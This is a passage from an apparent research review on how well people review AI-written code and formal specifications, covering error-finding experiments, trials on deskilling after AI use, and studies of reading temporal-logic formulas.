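Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. In the original paper, they had cautioned that the result might not hold for other problems. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. The experiment also studied people writing programs, and someone who would make an error when writing may still notice it when reading.

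Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for the shared faults. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or compilers and tests may remove most of the slips and leave the misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, the effect would be stronger in formal work, where the machine checks much more. Most of the errors that reach a human reviewer would then be ones that a second person is likely to share.

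N-version programming, which means writing several versions of a program from one specification, used to be too expensive for most projects. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), AI has made programs so cheap that people are experimenting with it again. Disagreements between the versions show a reviewer where to look for errors. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, particularly if one AI model wrote all the versions, because the same error could appear in every version.

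### What an AI author changes

When an AI writes the model, the reviewer has more distance from the text but knows it less well. For catching slips, knowing the text seems to matter slightly more. The best evidence for distance is the 1993 experiment, but its effect vanished within two weeks and the near replication did not find it. Several other experiments found that people proofread a text better when they know it. An engineer who never decided what the third rule of the lock should do can't notice that it differs from what they intended. The loss is probably modest, because the engineer can still work out what the rule does, or use the model checker to test whether process 2 can ever enter.

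Distance matters more for misconceptions, since an author almost certainly shares the ones in the text. A reviewer of an AI's model may believe something different. Knight and Leveson's result implies that this is less likely than the word "independent" suggests, and it becomes less likely still if the reviewer learns about the problem from the AI's explanation. For example, an engineer who reads that the two processes "take turns using the file" may never consider that one of them might no longer need it.

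Neither distance from the text nor acquaintance with it helps much with a requirement that the text leaves out.

The disguised-argument experiments suggest that reviewers could make better use of distance by settling on an answer before reading the AI's. The engineer could first write down a few things the lock must allow, such as process 1 entering twice in a row when process 2 doesn't need the file. The alternating lock fails that test immediately. Trouche and colleagues gave their participants a rival answer, which was correct whenever the participants' own was wrong. A reviewer who writes their own answer may get it wrong, but a disagreement with the AI's would still show them where to look.

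## Experiments on how well programmers understand code an AI wrote for them

Researchers have begun to compare writing code with delegating it to AI. Code is much closer to a formal model than an essay is, because it has an exact meaning and changing one character can break it. Most of the experiments test what people know about code they have just produced. Shen and Tamkin (2026) instead studied general skill, by testing people on a programming library that was new to them.

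The AI tools in these experiments leave programmers with different amounts of work. A chat assistant writes code as text, which the programmer has to copy or adapt to fit the program. A coding agent edits the programmer's files directly. Many agents can also run the program and fix what fails, so the programmer may never need to open the files.

### Searching for errors after writing with an assistant

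Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, ran the most direct test, because they measured whether people find errors. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers who knew at least some Java. The three small programming tasks were removing the last line break from a text, converting percentages to grades, and calculating an invoice from the customer type and order size.

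Each participant solved one task alone, solved one with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the remaining one. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. Participants learned the condition only after reading the description, so they had little reason to read some descriptions more carefully than others. Participants believed the study was about code quality and efficiency.

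The participants' code had to pass a set of tests. An experimenter then planted four errors in each program by hand, and the participants searched for them by reading the code without running it. They also searched a program they had never seen, which was written for the task they had not solved and contained five errors. A typical planted error was a number that was off by one, a reversed condition or a minus sign in place of a plus. The altered programs still compiled, so the programming tools gave no warning.

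| | Wrote the code alone | Used a chat assistant | Had never seen the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Share of marks that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Share of found errors that people recognised from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People missed 16 of the 140 errors in code they had written alone and 28 of the 140 in code they had produced with the assistant. The share of errors found was 8.5 points lower with the assistant, and the number missed was 75 per cent higher. This result is not very secure, because the difference is only 12 errors among 35 people. The main statistical test used the time per error found, which combines speed and success. By that measure, people were 22 per cent faster on code they had written alone, with a plausible range of about 1 to 38 per cent.

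A difference in suspicion does not explain the difference in hits. Participants made three wrong marks in their own code and four in the AI-assisted code, compared with 17 in the code they had never seen. These figures are shares of the marks people made, whereas a false alarm rate would be a share of the sound code. Carelessness during the search is also unlikely to explain the difference in hits, because everyone knew there were errors to find and people spent longer on the AI-assisted code.

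Memory seems to explain most of the difference. After the search, the researchers asked participants how they had noticed each error. Taken at face value, the answers mean that people spotted about 52 per cent of all the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, and 27 per cent of those in the AI-assisted code. Of the remaining errors, they found about 76 per cent in their own code and 72 per cent in the AI-assisted code. These figures are rough, because people may misjudge how they noticed something, and the errors they spotted from memory may also have been the easiest to find. But they suggest that writing the code helped people recognise changes to it much more than it helped them reason about it.

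As in most of the proofreading experiments, people had seen a correct version first, because the code passed its tests before the experimenter altered it. The result therefore applies best when an AI edits working code and the programmer has to notice that the edit broke something. A programmer who wrote the original code has an advantage in that situation.

Writing code may also help programmers find errors later, even if they don't remember the code itself. Five participants thought that the mistakes they had made while programming showed them where to look. Someone who accepts a correct solution at the first attempt doesn't find out, for example, how easy it is to put the grade boundaries in the wrong order.

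Some of what participants remembered about the code they wrote themselves may be due to the extra time they spent on it. They took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average to write a solution alone, 70 per cent longer than the 14 minutes 31 seconds they took with the assistant. To separate the effect of time from the effect of writing the code, researchers would have to ask some people to spend the saved ten minutes studying the AI's code.

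Participants did not do this of their own accord. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how much they checked their code in the two conditions, and ten of them said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Participants spent 30 seconds longer searching for errors in the AI-assisted code, far less than the ten minutes the assistant had saved them, but they also missed more errors. Oertel and colleagues use the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to work on it.

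Participants whose final programs contained more code copied straight from the assistant's replies found errors more slowly, as did those who copied more of the task description into their prompts. Those who did both were especially slow. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and nobody told participants how much to copy, so people who were less able or less interested may simply have copied more.

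Many participants did not notice a difference in their understanding. Before they knew they would have to search for errors, 18 of 33 rated their understanding of the two programs equally, 12 rated their own code higher, and three rated the AI-assisted code higher. Still, people who rated their understanding of a program higher found its errors faster. Impressions of who had written the code were less reliable than these ratings. One participant said that human code is easier to understand and gave the unseen program as an example, but an AI had written it.

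An AI had written the unseen program for two of the three tasks, so this condition fairly imitates the position of a reviewer who receives finished AI code and a description of what it should do. Such a reviewer finds about two thirds of the errors and makes more wrong marks. People who used the chat assistant were much better prepared. To get a working program, they had to describe the problem, judge the replies, and fit the code into place, and they evidently learned something from this.

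Participants may have learned more from this assistant than they would have from a better one. It was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that the researchers ran on their own computer with its reasoning mode switched off. When they gave it only the description of the grades task, its first attempt failed in all ten trials. Participants therefore had to find out what was wrong with its code, which gave them a reason to read it. A stronger model would remove that reason. It might also write code that is closer to what programmers expect, as Oertel and colleagues point out, and therefore easier to follow.

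### When an agent writes the code

Someone who works with a coding agent could end up closer to the reviewer who has never seen the code. No experiment has repeated the search for seeded errors with agent users, but *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they know their code.

In the experiment, 54 computer science students built a browser game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half used an agent that edited their files, summarised its changes and let them accept or reject each one. The others used a restricted chatbot that could not see their code, gave only a few lines of general syntax at a time, and refused requests to write the game. These students had to write most of the program themselves, so the experiment compares an agent with something like a reference manual. An ordinary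 chat assistant, which writes whole functions on request, would fall between the two.

The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the 15 requirements. Everyone then took a surprise quiz of 12 questions about their own code. Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their game, using only the restricted chatbot.

On this second task, the agent group's advantage nearly disappeared. It met an estimated 4 percentage points more of the requirements than the other group, with a plausible range from 16 points fewer to 24 points more. The analysis suggests that starting from better code raised the agent group's result by about 18 points, while understanding that code less well lowered it by about 20. This breakdown is less trustworthy than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers could randomly assign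 the tool but not the understanding. Able students may understand their code better and also extend it better for other reasons.

The agent group did clearly worse on the questions about their code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The size of the gap depended a great deal on the type of question:

| Question | Agent | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
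| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is the purpose of this piece of code? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed in a given way? | 74% | 75% |

Students answered without their code in view, apart from the piece that a question displayed, whereas a real reviewer has the code on the screen. The largest gap was on the second question, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Students with the agent could barely recognise their own code, but a reviewer doesn't need to recognise it. The two pieces of code in that question did the same thing, so neither was an error.

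The question about purpose matters more. Students with the agent scored 23 points lower on it, even though they could see the code. Someone who is wrong about what a function is for will have trouble judging whether it does what it should. In a real review, however, they could also check how the rest of the program uses the function, which the students could not do.

The last type of question comes closest to testing whether students can find errors. In one example, students had to work out that the game's status message would never update if an identifier was changed in one file but not in another. The groups did equally well on these questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves. Each student answered only about three of them, so the result is compatible with a gap of about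 17 points in either direction.

The two groups also had different programs to remember. The file with the game's logic averaged 125 lines in the agent group and 83 in the other, partly because the agent completed more of the task. Within the agent group, students with shorter files and fewer comments tended to understand their code better. The researchers checked whether students who had completed less of the game got easier questions, and found little sign of it.

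Skill at web programming, which the researchers tested beforehand, predicted understanding in both groups but predicted success at building the game only in the chatbot group. In the agent group, weaker programmers built games as good as those of stronger programmers but understood the code less. A manager therefore could not have used the finished games to decide which of these students to trust with a review.

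*More Code, Less Understanding*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, reports a larger experiment under conditions closer to ordinary work. Its 69 participants, including 14 professional developers, worked on one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. An AI model then wrote technical questions about the code each person had just produced. The median score was 87.5 per cent after working with AI and 100 per cent after working without it, while the median completeness of the work more than doubled with AI.

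This is good evidence that the loss is not limited to students or to one unusual chatbot. The size of the loss is harder to interpret. At least half of the scores without AI were perfect, so the questions were probably too easy to show how well those people knew their code. People with AI also got much further with the task, so they generally had more to answer questions about.

### Two studies that found little or no difference

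Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add two similar features to a sports web application of about 3,800 lines that someone else had written. They added one without AI and the other with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions inside the editor. Copilot cut the time students needed for the first part of the task from about 21 minutes to 11, and raised the average number of tests passed from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. In the quizzes that followed, students scored 7.9 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.3 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

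The study was too small to rule out a moderate loss. If a person's two scores are moderately correlated, an experiment with 15 people has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop of 2.4 points out of 15, but would usually miss a drop of one point. An experiment of this size would detect an effect as large as the one in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, relative to the variation in people's results, only about one time in four.

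The order of the tasks could also have hidden a loss. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they started using Copilot. That familiarity alone should have raised their scores the second time. The researchers chose this order so that using Copilot could not influence how people worked without it, but as a result they can't separate the effect of the tool from that of practice.

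In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding through the AIRELI Persona* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), students added user registration to an online shop with a larger code base of nearly 250 files. Only some could use ChatGPT. Afterwards, the students sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions. According to Qiao and colleagues, those with and without ChatGPT understood the code about equally well.

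With 21 students in two groups, this experiment was even less likely to detect a loss. If the true difference had been 0.8 standard deviations, roughly the gap between agent and chatbot users, an experiment this small would have detected it only about 40% of the time.

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the average also hides large differences between people. They sorted the participants into three types. Self-sufficient developers understood, planned and made their own changes. Understanding-gated developers planned their own changes and relied on AI to carry them out. AI-steered developers were quick with AI, struggled without it and understood little. The description is plausible, but the researchers derived the types from the same data they used to compare them. They sorted participants partly by how well they coped without AI, so it is not surprising that the types differed in understanding.

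The studies may also disagree because they asked about different code. The experiments that found a clear loss tested people on code they had just produced, alone or with AI. Qiao and colleagues asked mostly about code written before the students started, such as what three functions do when a user updates a profile. Their students got only about half of the marks even without AI. They may have learned so little about the application in a 30-minute task that using Copilot could not reduce their understanding much.

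So the two studies don't contradict the others. They suggest that using AI on an existing system doesn't always cause a very large loss of understanding, but they don't rule out a loss as large as the one Oertel and colleagues found.

### Whether people read the code

Reviewers are more likely to catch an error if they examine the part that contains it, and with an agent they often don't. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens and brain activity of 11 students who each worked for 20 minutes with a coding agent and 20 minutes with a chat assistant. One session was on the student's own project and the other on an unfamiliar code base. The researchers divided each session into cycles from one prompt to the next and noted what students looked at during each cycle.

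With the chat assistant, students read code in 73 per cent of the cycles on their own projects and 62 per cent on the unfamiliar code. With the agent, the figures were 29 and 34 per cent. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers left out cycles in which students checked nothing and counted moving between files as reading. Students using the agent mostly checked the running application. They looked at it in 83 per cent of cycles, compared with 47 per cent with the chat assistant. The most common pattern with the agent was to go straight from the prompt to the application, without reading the code or the agent's account of its changes.

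Trying out a program can reveal errors that are hard to see in the code, but only in the situations the user thinks to try. Someone who tested the repaired lock by letting process 1 in and out, then process 2, would see it work, but a reader of the third rule might notice that the processes have to alternate.

Schutz and colleagues did not measure understanding, so their figures can't show how much the students lost by not reading. The brain recordings don't show this either. The researchers interpret them as signs that students were less invested when they worked with the agent, but under no less mental strain. However, the data come from a portable headset, and for one combination of tool and project, only three people had usable recordings.

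Other experiments found that people who looked at the code more understood it better. In Balepur and colleagues' agent group, the seven students who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78 per cent on the questions about their code. The six who at some point accepted changes automatically, by sending the next prompt, averaged 62 per cent. The first group already knew more about web programming, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for that. Even the students who went file by file scored lower on average than those who had used the restricted chatbot.

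Qiao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Copilot. The half of their students who understood the application better went back about 11 times per session to look at the code after changing it, while the other half did so about twice. Students with lower scores spent 24 per cent of their time reading Copilot's replies, compared with 8 per cent for those with higher scores. Reading an AI's explanation of its code is apparently a poor substitute for reading the code, though students who are already lost may also need more explanation.

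Experienced developers don't necessarily read more of the code an AI writes for them. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten developers with at least three years of professional experience as they used an agent to extend an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. One developer's solution passed 112 of 136 tests, but when the researchers asked how it worked, the developer admitted to not having looked at any files and scored zero out of 14 for understanding.

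That was an extreme case. Four of the other nine developers combined good test results with good explanations, yet spent only 1.5 per cent of their time viewing code. They spent about a quarter of it watching the agent read files, make edits and run commands, and they tested the application themselves more than the others did. Developers who follow the process and test the result may understand an agent's work well enough to explain the main mechanism to an interviewer. Nobody tested whether these four could find an error in the code.

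None of this shows that telling people to read the code would improve their understanding. In every case people chose how closely to look, and the careful ones may have differed in other ways. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving everyone the same agent, randomly requiring half of them to approve changes file by file, and planting errors for both groups to find.

### Limits that the experiments share

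The experiments that found a loss used small tasks. Each of Oertel and colleagues' tasks called for a single method, and Balepur and colleagues' students worked on three short files. Three of Oertel's participants saw little or no difference in their understanding of tasks this small but expected one in larger systems. That seems reasonable, since a large system has more connections to keep track of. But people also forget most of the details of a large system, including the parts they wrote, and in the experiments on prose the advantage of generating a text almost vanished for long texts. The loss could therefore grow or shrink as systems get larger.

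The delays were also short, since people answered questions or searched for errors in the same session in which they had produced the code. This is realistic for reviewing an AI's work as it arrives, but not for repairing it six months later. Much of the advantage in finding errors came from memory, so it would probably shrink as people forgot the code. An understanding of why the code is structured as it is might last longer, but no study has measured whether people who wrote the code retain more of that understanding.

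Most participants were students, but the account of worked examples and expertise predicts that experienced programmers lose more by delegating. Oertel and colleagues included professionals but did not report whether they lost more. People who rated their own programming skill one point higher on a five-point scale found errors 37 per cent faster. This difference is larger than the one between self-written and AI-assisted code, so an expert who delegates could still review better than a novice who writes everything.

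The AI systems were also weaker than current ones. The students in Alakmeh and colleagues' study used GPT-4o, and those in Balepur and colleagues' study used GPT-4.1. People had to correct these models more often than current ones, and presumably learned something about the code as they did.

For formal work, the kind of error matters most. Oertel and colleagues planted errors by making small changes to correct programs, and gave participants a description of the task alongside the code. A test suite, a model checker or a failed proof often exposes such slips without human help. None of the experiments tested whether people could find the errors that machine checks leave to the reviewer, such as a requirement that the AI had omitted or misunderstood.

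## Trials and field data on skill after working with AI

Working with AI could keep reviewers who are still learning from acquiring general skill, and could cause those who already have it to lose it for lack of practice.

There is much more evidence that AI hinders learning than that it erodes existing skills. Several randomised trials found that people learned less when an AI gave them the answers, although at least one found that they learned more. The evidence that skilled people get worse comes mainly from one study of Polish doctors, and later studies of other doctors did not find the same decline.

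### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned half the developers a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. The other half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones.

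The developers then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had known a quiz was coming, but the researchers had also asked them to work as fast as they could.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points or 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, gives the averages as 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, a slightly wider gap. The group with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

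The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Of the skills tested, debugging is the closest to a reviewer's job. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which fits what some of Oertel and colleagues' participants said. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, and the 14 questions included only a few of each type.

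More than half of the developers had been programming for at least seven years, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience. Experienced people can therefore also fail to learn something new when an AI helps them. Nobody knew Trio at the start, so the trial could not show anyone losing skill in it.

The researchers watched screen recordings of the group with AI and sorted people by how they had used it:

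| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
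| Relied on it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the developers without AI, while the twelve in the last three rows averaged about 33 per cent. Asking for explanations may have prevented the loss, but Anthropic says that the analysis does not establish a causal link. Each group had only two to seven members, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who already understood this kind of programming may have been more inclined to ask about concepts.

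Random assignment makes the overall gap more trustworthy if participants followed their assignments. In two early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. The researchers expect coding agents to cause a larger loss than their chat assistant did, because agent users don't have to think through their questions as carefully, but the trial did not include an agent.

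### Answers, hints and explanations

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial that randomised both access to AI and the kind of help it gave. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part, in about fifty mathematics classes with four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a standard version of GPT-4, some with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but withheld the answers, and some without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI.

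*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such studies, reports that pupils with standard GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils with no AI, but 17 per cent worse on the exam. It also reports that pupils with the tutor did 127 per cent better in practice than those with no AI, and about as well on the exam. The tutor's safeguards therefore seem to have prevented most or all of the harm, but despite their much better practice results, these pupils were no more capable on their own than those who had no AI. Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used the standard version as a "crutch". According to Knowledge at Wharton, pupils were also too optimistic about how much they had learned with AI, so they would not have noticed the harm themselves.

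The researchers assigned the versions, so this is better evidence that the form of help matters than Shen and Tamkin's small groups provide. It doesn't show exactly what the pupils did differently, since someone can click through hints without thinking or study a complete answer closely.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it. Afterwards, working alone, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. According to Fan, the loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. A reviewer who gave up early would miss an error like the one in the lock model, which is found only by continuing to look after each line has seemed correct.

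Most of these tests came soon after the practice, but Fan describes a trial by Barcaui with 120 people that included a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others, so the loss is not always a brief effect of taking the AI away.

Other trials found that skill improved after working with AI. Contractor and Reyes, also in Fan's review, found that access to an assistant raised the scores of 211 people on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. In a trial with 968 people, Kumar and colleagues found that participants who practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them improved by nearly one standard deviation. The equivalent in formal modelling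 would be an engineer writing the model and an AI reviewing it, which is the reverse of the arrangement that raises concerns about lost skill.

### Puzzles and programming contests

The loss of skill seems to depend on whether people keep thinking for themselves, which is harder to randomise than access to a tool. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to influence this by deducting points for help. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles in which they had to combine five rules to work out the order of six objects. People worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point, and the researchers randomly set the deduction low or high. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right.

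Everyone tended to improve with practice, so the comparison is between larger and smaller gains. Between the first and last phases, people without access to help gained 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive help gained 1.66, and those with cheap help gained 1.32. This order would fit easy help displacing practice, but the evidence is weak, as the difference between cheap help and none was not significant by the usual standard even on a one-sided test. Of the 82 people with access to help, 33 never asked for it, which would dilute any effect.

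In the last phase, people who had earlier had access to cheap help were as accurate as the others but slower. They took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without access. A reviewer with plenty of time might not notice this loss of speed.

Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time working before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, how often people asked made no difference. The pattern agrees with the other trials, but it doesn't show that waiting longer before asking causes people to learn more, because people who were picking up the puzzles quickly may not have needed help until later.

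Field data cover longer periods than trials but are weaker evidence of cause. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he inferred it from a pattern in their practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries after an error. After ChatGPT's release, users who fitted this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall equal to 6 per cent of the average gain.

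This difference is small and may have nothing to do with AI. The shift towards the pattern did not coincide closely with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and a careful programmer who tests code before submitting it would produce a similar pattern. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of unaided skill, because the website's contests are unsupervised and people can use AI in them.

Yao found no clear link between the pattern and slower progress among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among those who began competing in the AI era, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with somewhat better team results at the supervised finals. He suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. This is plausible, but it is an explanation fitted to a correlation. People who reach such finals differ from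 other users in talent and ambition as well as in how they practise.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

All these people were learning a skill or still improving at one. Researchers usually turn to colonoscopy for evidence that people lose a skill they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor looks.

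*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations done without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10.

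The adenoma detection rate can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because the patients have fewer. Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so a hit rate can't be calculated. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the two causes unless everything else stays the same, and conditions at these centres changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the records don't show how long they spent looking.

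The drop in adenoma detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They could adjust less fully for the reasons for the examinations, which were unknown for more than a third of the patients. The centres that had found the most adenomas at first also had the largest drops, as happens when an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4 per cent they had found before they had AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had come to depend on the AI and that it did not fully make up for this. If so, trials that compare examinations with and without AI may exaggerate its benefits, because the doctors in the comparison group have already got worse. A group of similar doctors who never received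 the AI would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for skills built over decades to fade, especially as the doctors still worked without AI on some days. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that people who rely on a tool for one part of a task practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI off. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the Polish study's researchers wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

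### Later evidence on skilled people

A Norwegian trial in 2026 did not find a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres:

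| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed reliably between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range includes a moderate decline but not one as large, in relative terms, as in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors did worse without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect might therefore be real but temporary.

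The trial is a weaker test of dependence than it looks. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also had no comparison group without AI, and the less experienced doctors kept gaining experience for well over a year, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients at a Japanese centre where half of the examination rooms had AI. Doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years. Henry and East (2026) objected that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that AI distracts them with trivial growths. Their objection concerns how doctors perform while using AI, rather than whether they lose skill without it. In reply, the Japanese researchers said that studies of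 deskilling differ too much in method to support definite conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one.

The best-designed test of experienced people is a trial by Autor and colleagues, who randomly gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms access to an AI tool for three months. According to the newsletter The Signal, the lawyers given access then outperformed the others by 0.32 standard deviations on a test without AI. The planned tasks in the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, included both writing drafts and criticising existing ones, with raters who did not know which lawyers had used AI.

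Only the senior lawyers benefited on average, doing 0.45 standard deviations better than their counterparts. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but Yao reports that more of them did well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. The account of worked examples predicts that experts lose more by delegating, at least in their understanding of the particular work. These lawyers' general skill showed the opposite pattern, possibly because the seniors knew enough to judge the AI's drafts and learn from them. If formal work is similar, a team has less reason to worry about its experienced modellers, at least over a few months, than about new engineers who start out reviewing models without ever having written one.

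## Experiments on people checking formal specifications and proofs

The experiments on code planted small errors in correct programs, whereas a reviewer of formal work more often has to judge whether a specification with no visible fault matches what people wanted. Researchers have tested how well people understand formal specifications since the 1990s. Their results show that the reviewer's task is hard even for people with training, but they can't show what a person loses by delegating the writing, because most participants read specifications that someone else had written.

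### Rules for a game of capture the flag

Temporal logic is a family of languages for stating what must happen over time. Two of its main operators are G ("globally"), which means that something holds at every moment, and F ("finally"), which means that it holds at some moment. Signal temporal logic adds measured quantities and time limits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, give this formula as a simple case from the research literature:

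φ = (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where

- φ₁ = G[470, 491] (*z* < 1.69)
- φ₂ = G[473, 490] (*v* ≥ 3.31)
- φ₃ = F[473, 491] (*y* < 10.54)

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The formula holds if either *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491 and *v* stays at 3.31 or more from time 473 to time 490, or *z* fails to stay below 1.69 and *y* is below 10.54 at some moment between times 473 and 491. Even in words, the formula is easy to misread. ¬φ₁ means that *z* reaches 1.69 at least once, but a hurried reader may take it to mean that *z* is never below 1.69.

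Many researchers have recommended such formulas because, they say, people can understand them. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

They therefore ran an experiment with 62 adults, recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from formal methods research groups. Each person judged 30 cases from a set of 60. Each case showed the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid, with rules in signal temporal logic for how the blue team could move. Blue wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Participants chose one of three answers: the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win; no plan could obey them; or some plan could obey them and still lose. Everyone was taught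 the notation and practised with feedback beforehand, and earned money for each correct answer.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45 per cent. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

People gave far more right answers than wrong ones when the rules were valid, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to approve rules "affirmation bias". Rules that allow a loss are the errors a reviewer has to find. Some of the wrong answers about them may have been "no plan can obey these rules", which still rejects the specification, though for the wrong reason. People may therefore have approved a smaller share of the bad rules than they got wrong.

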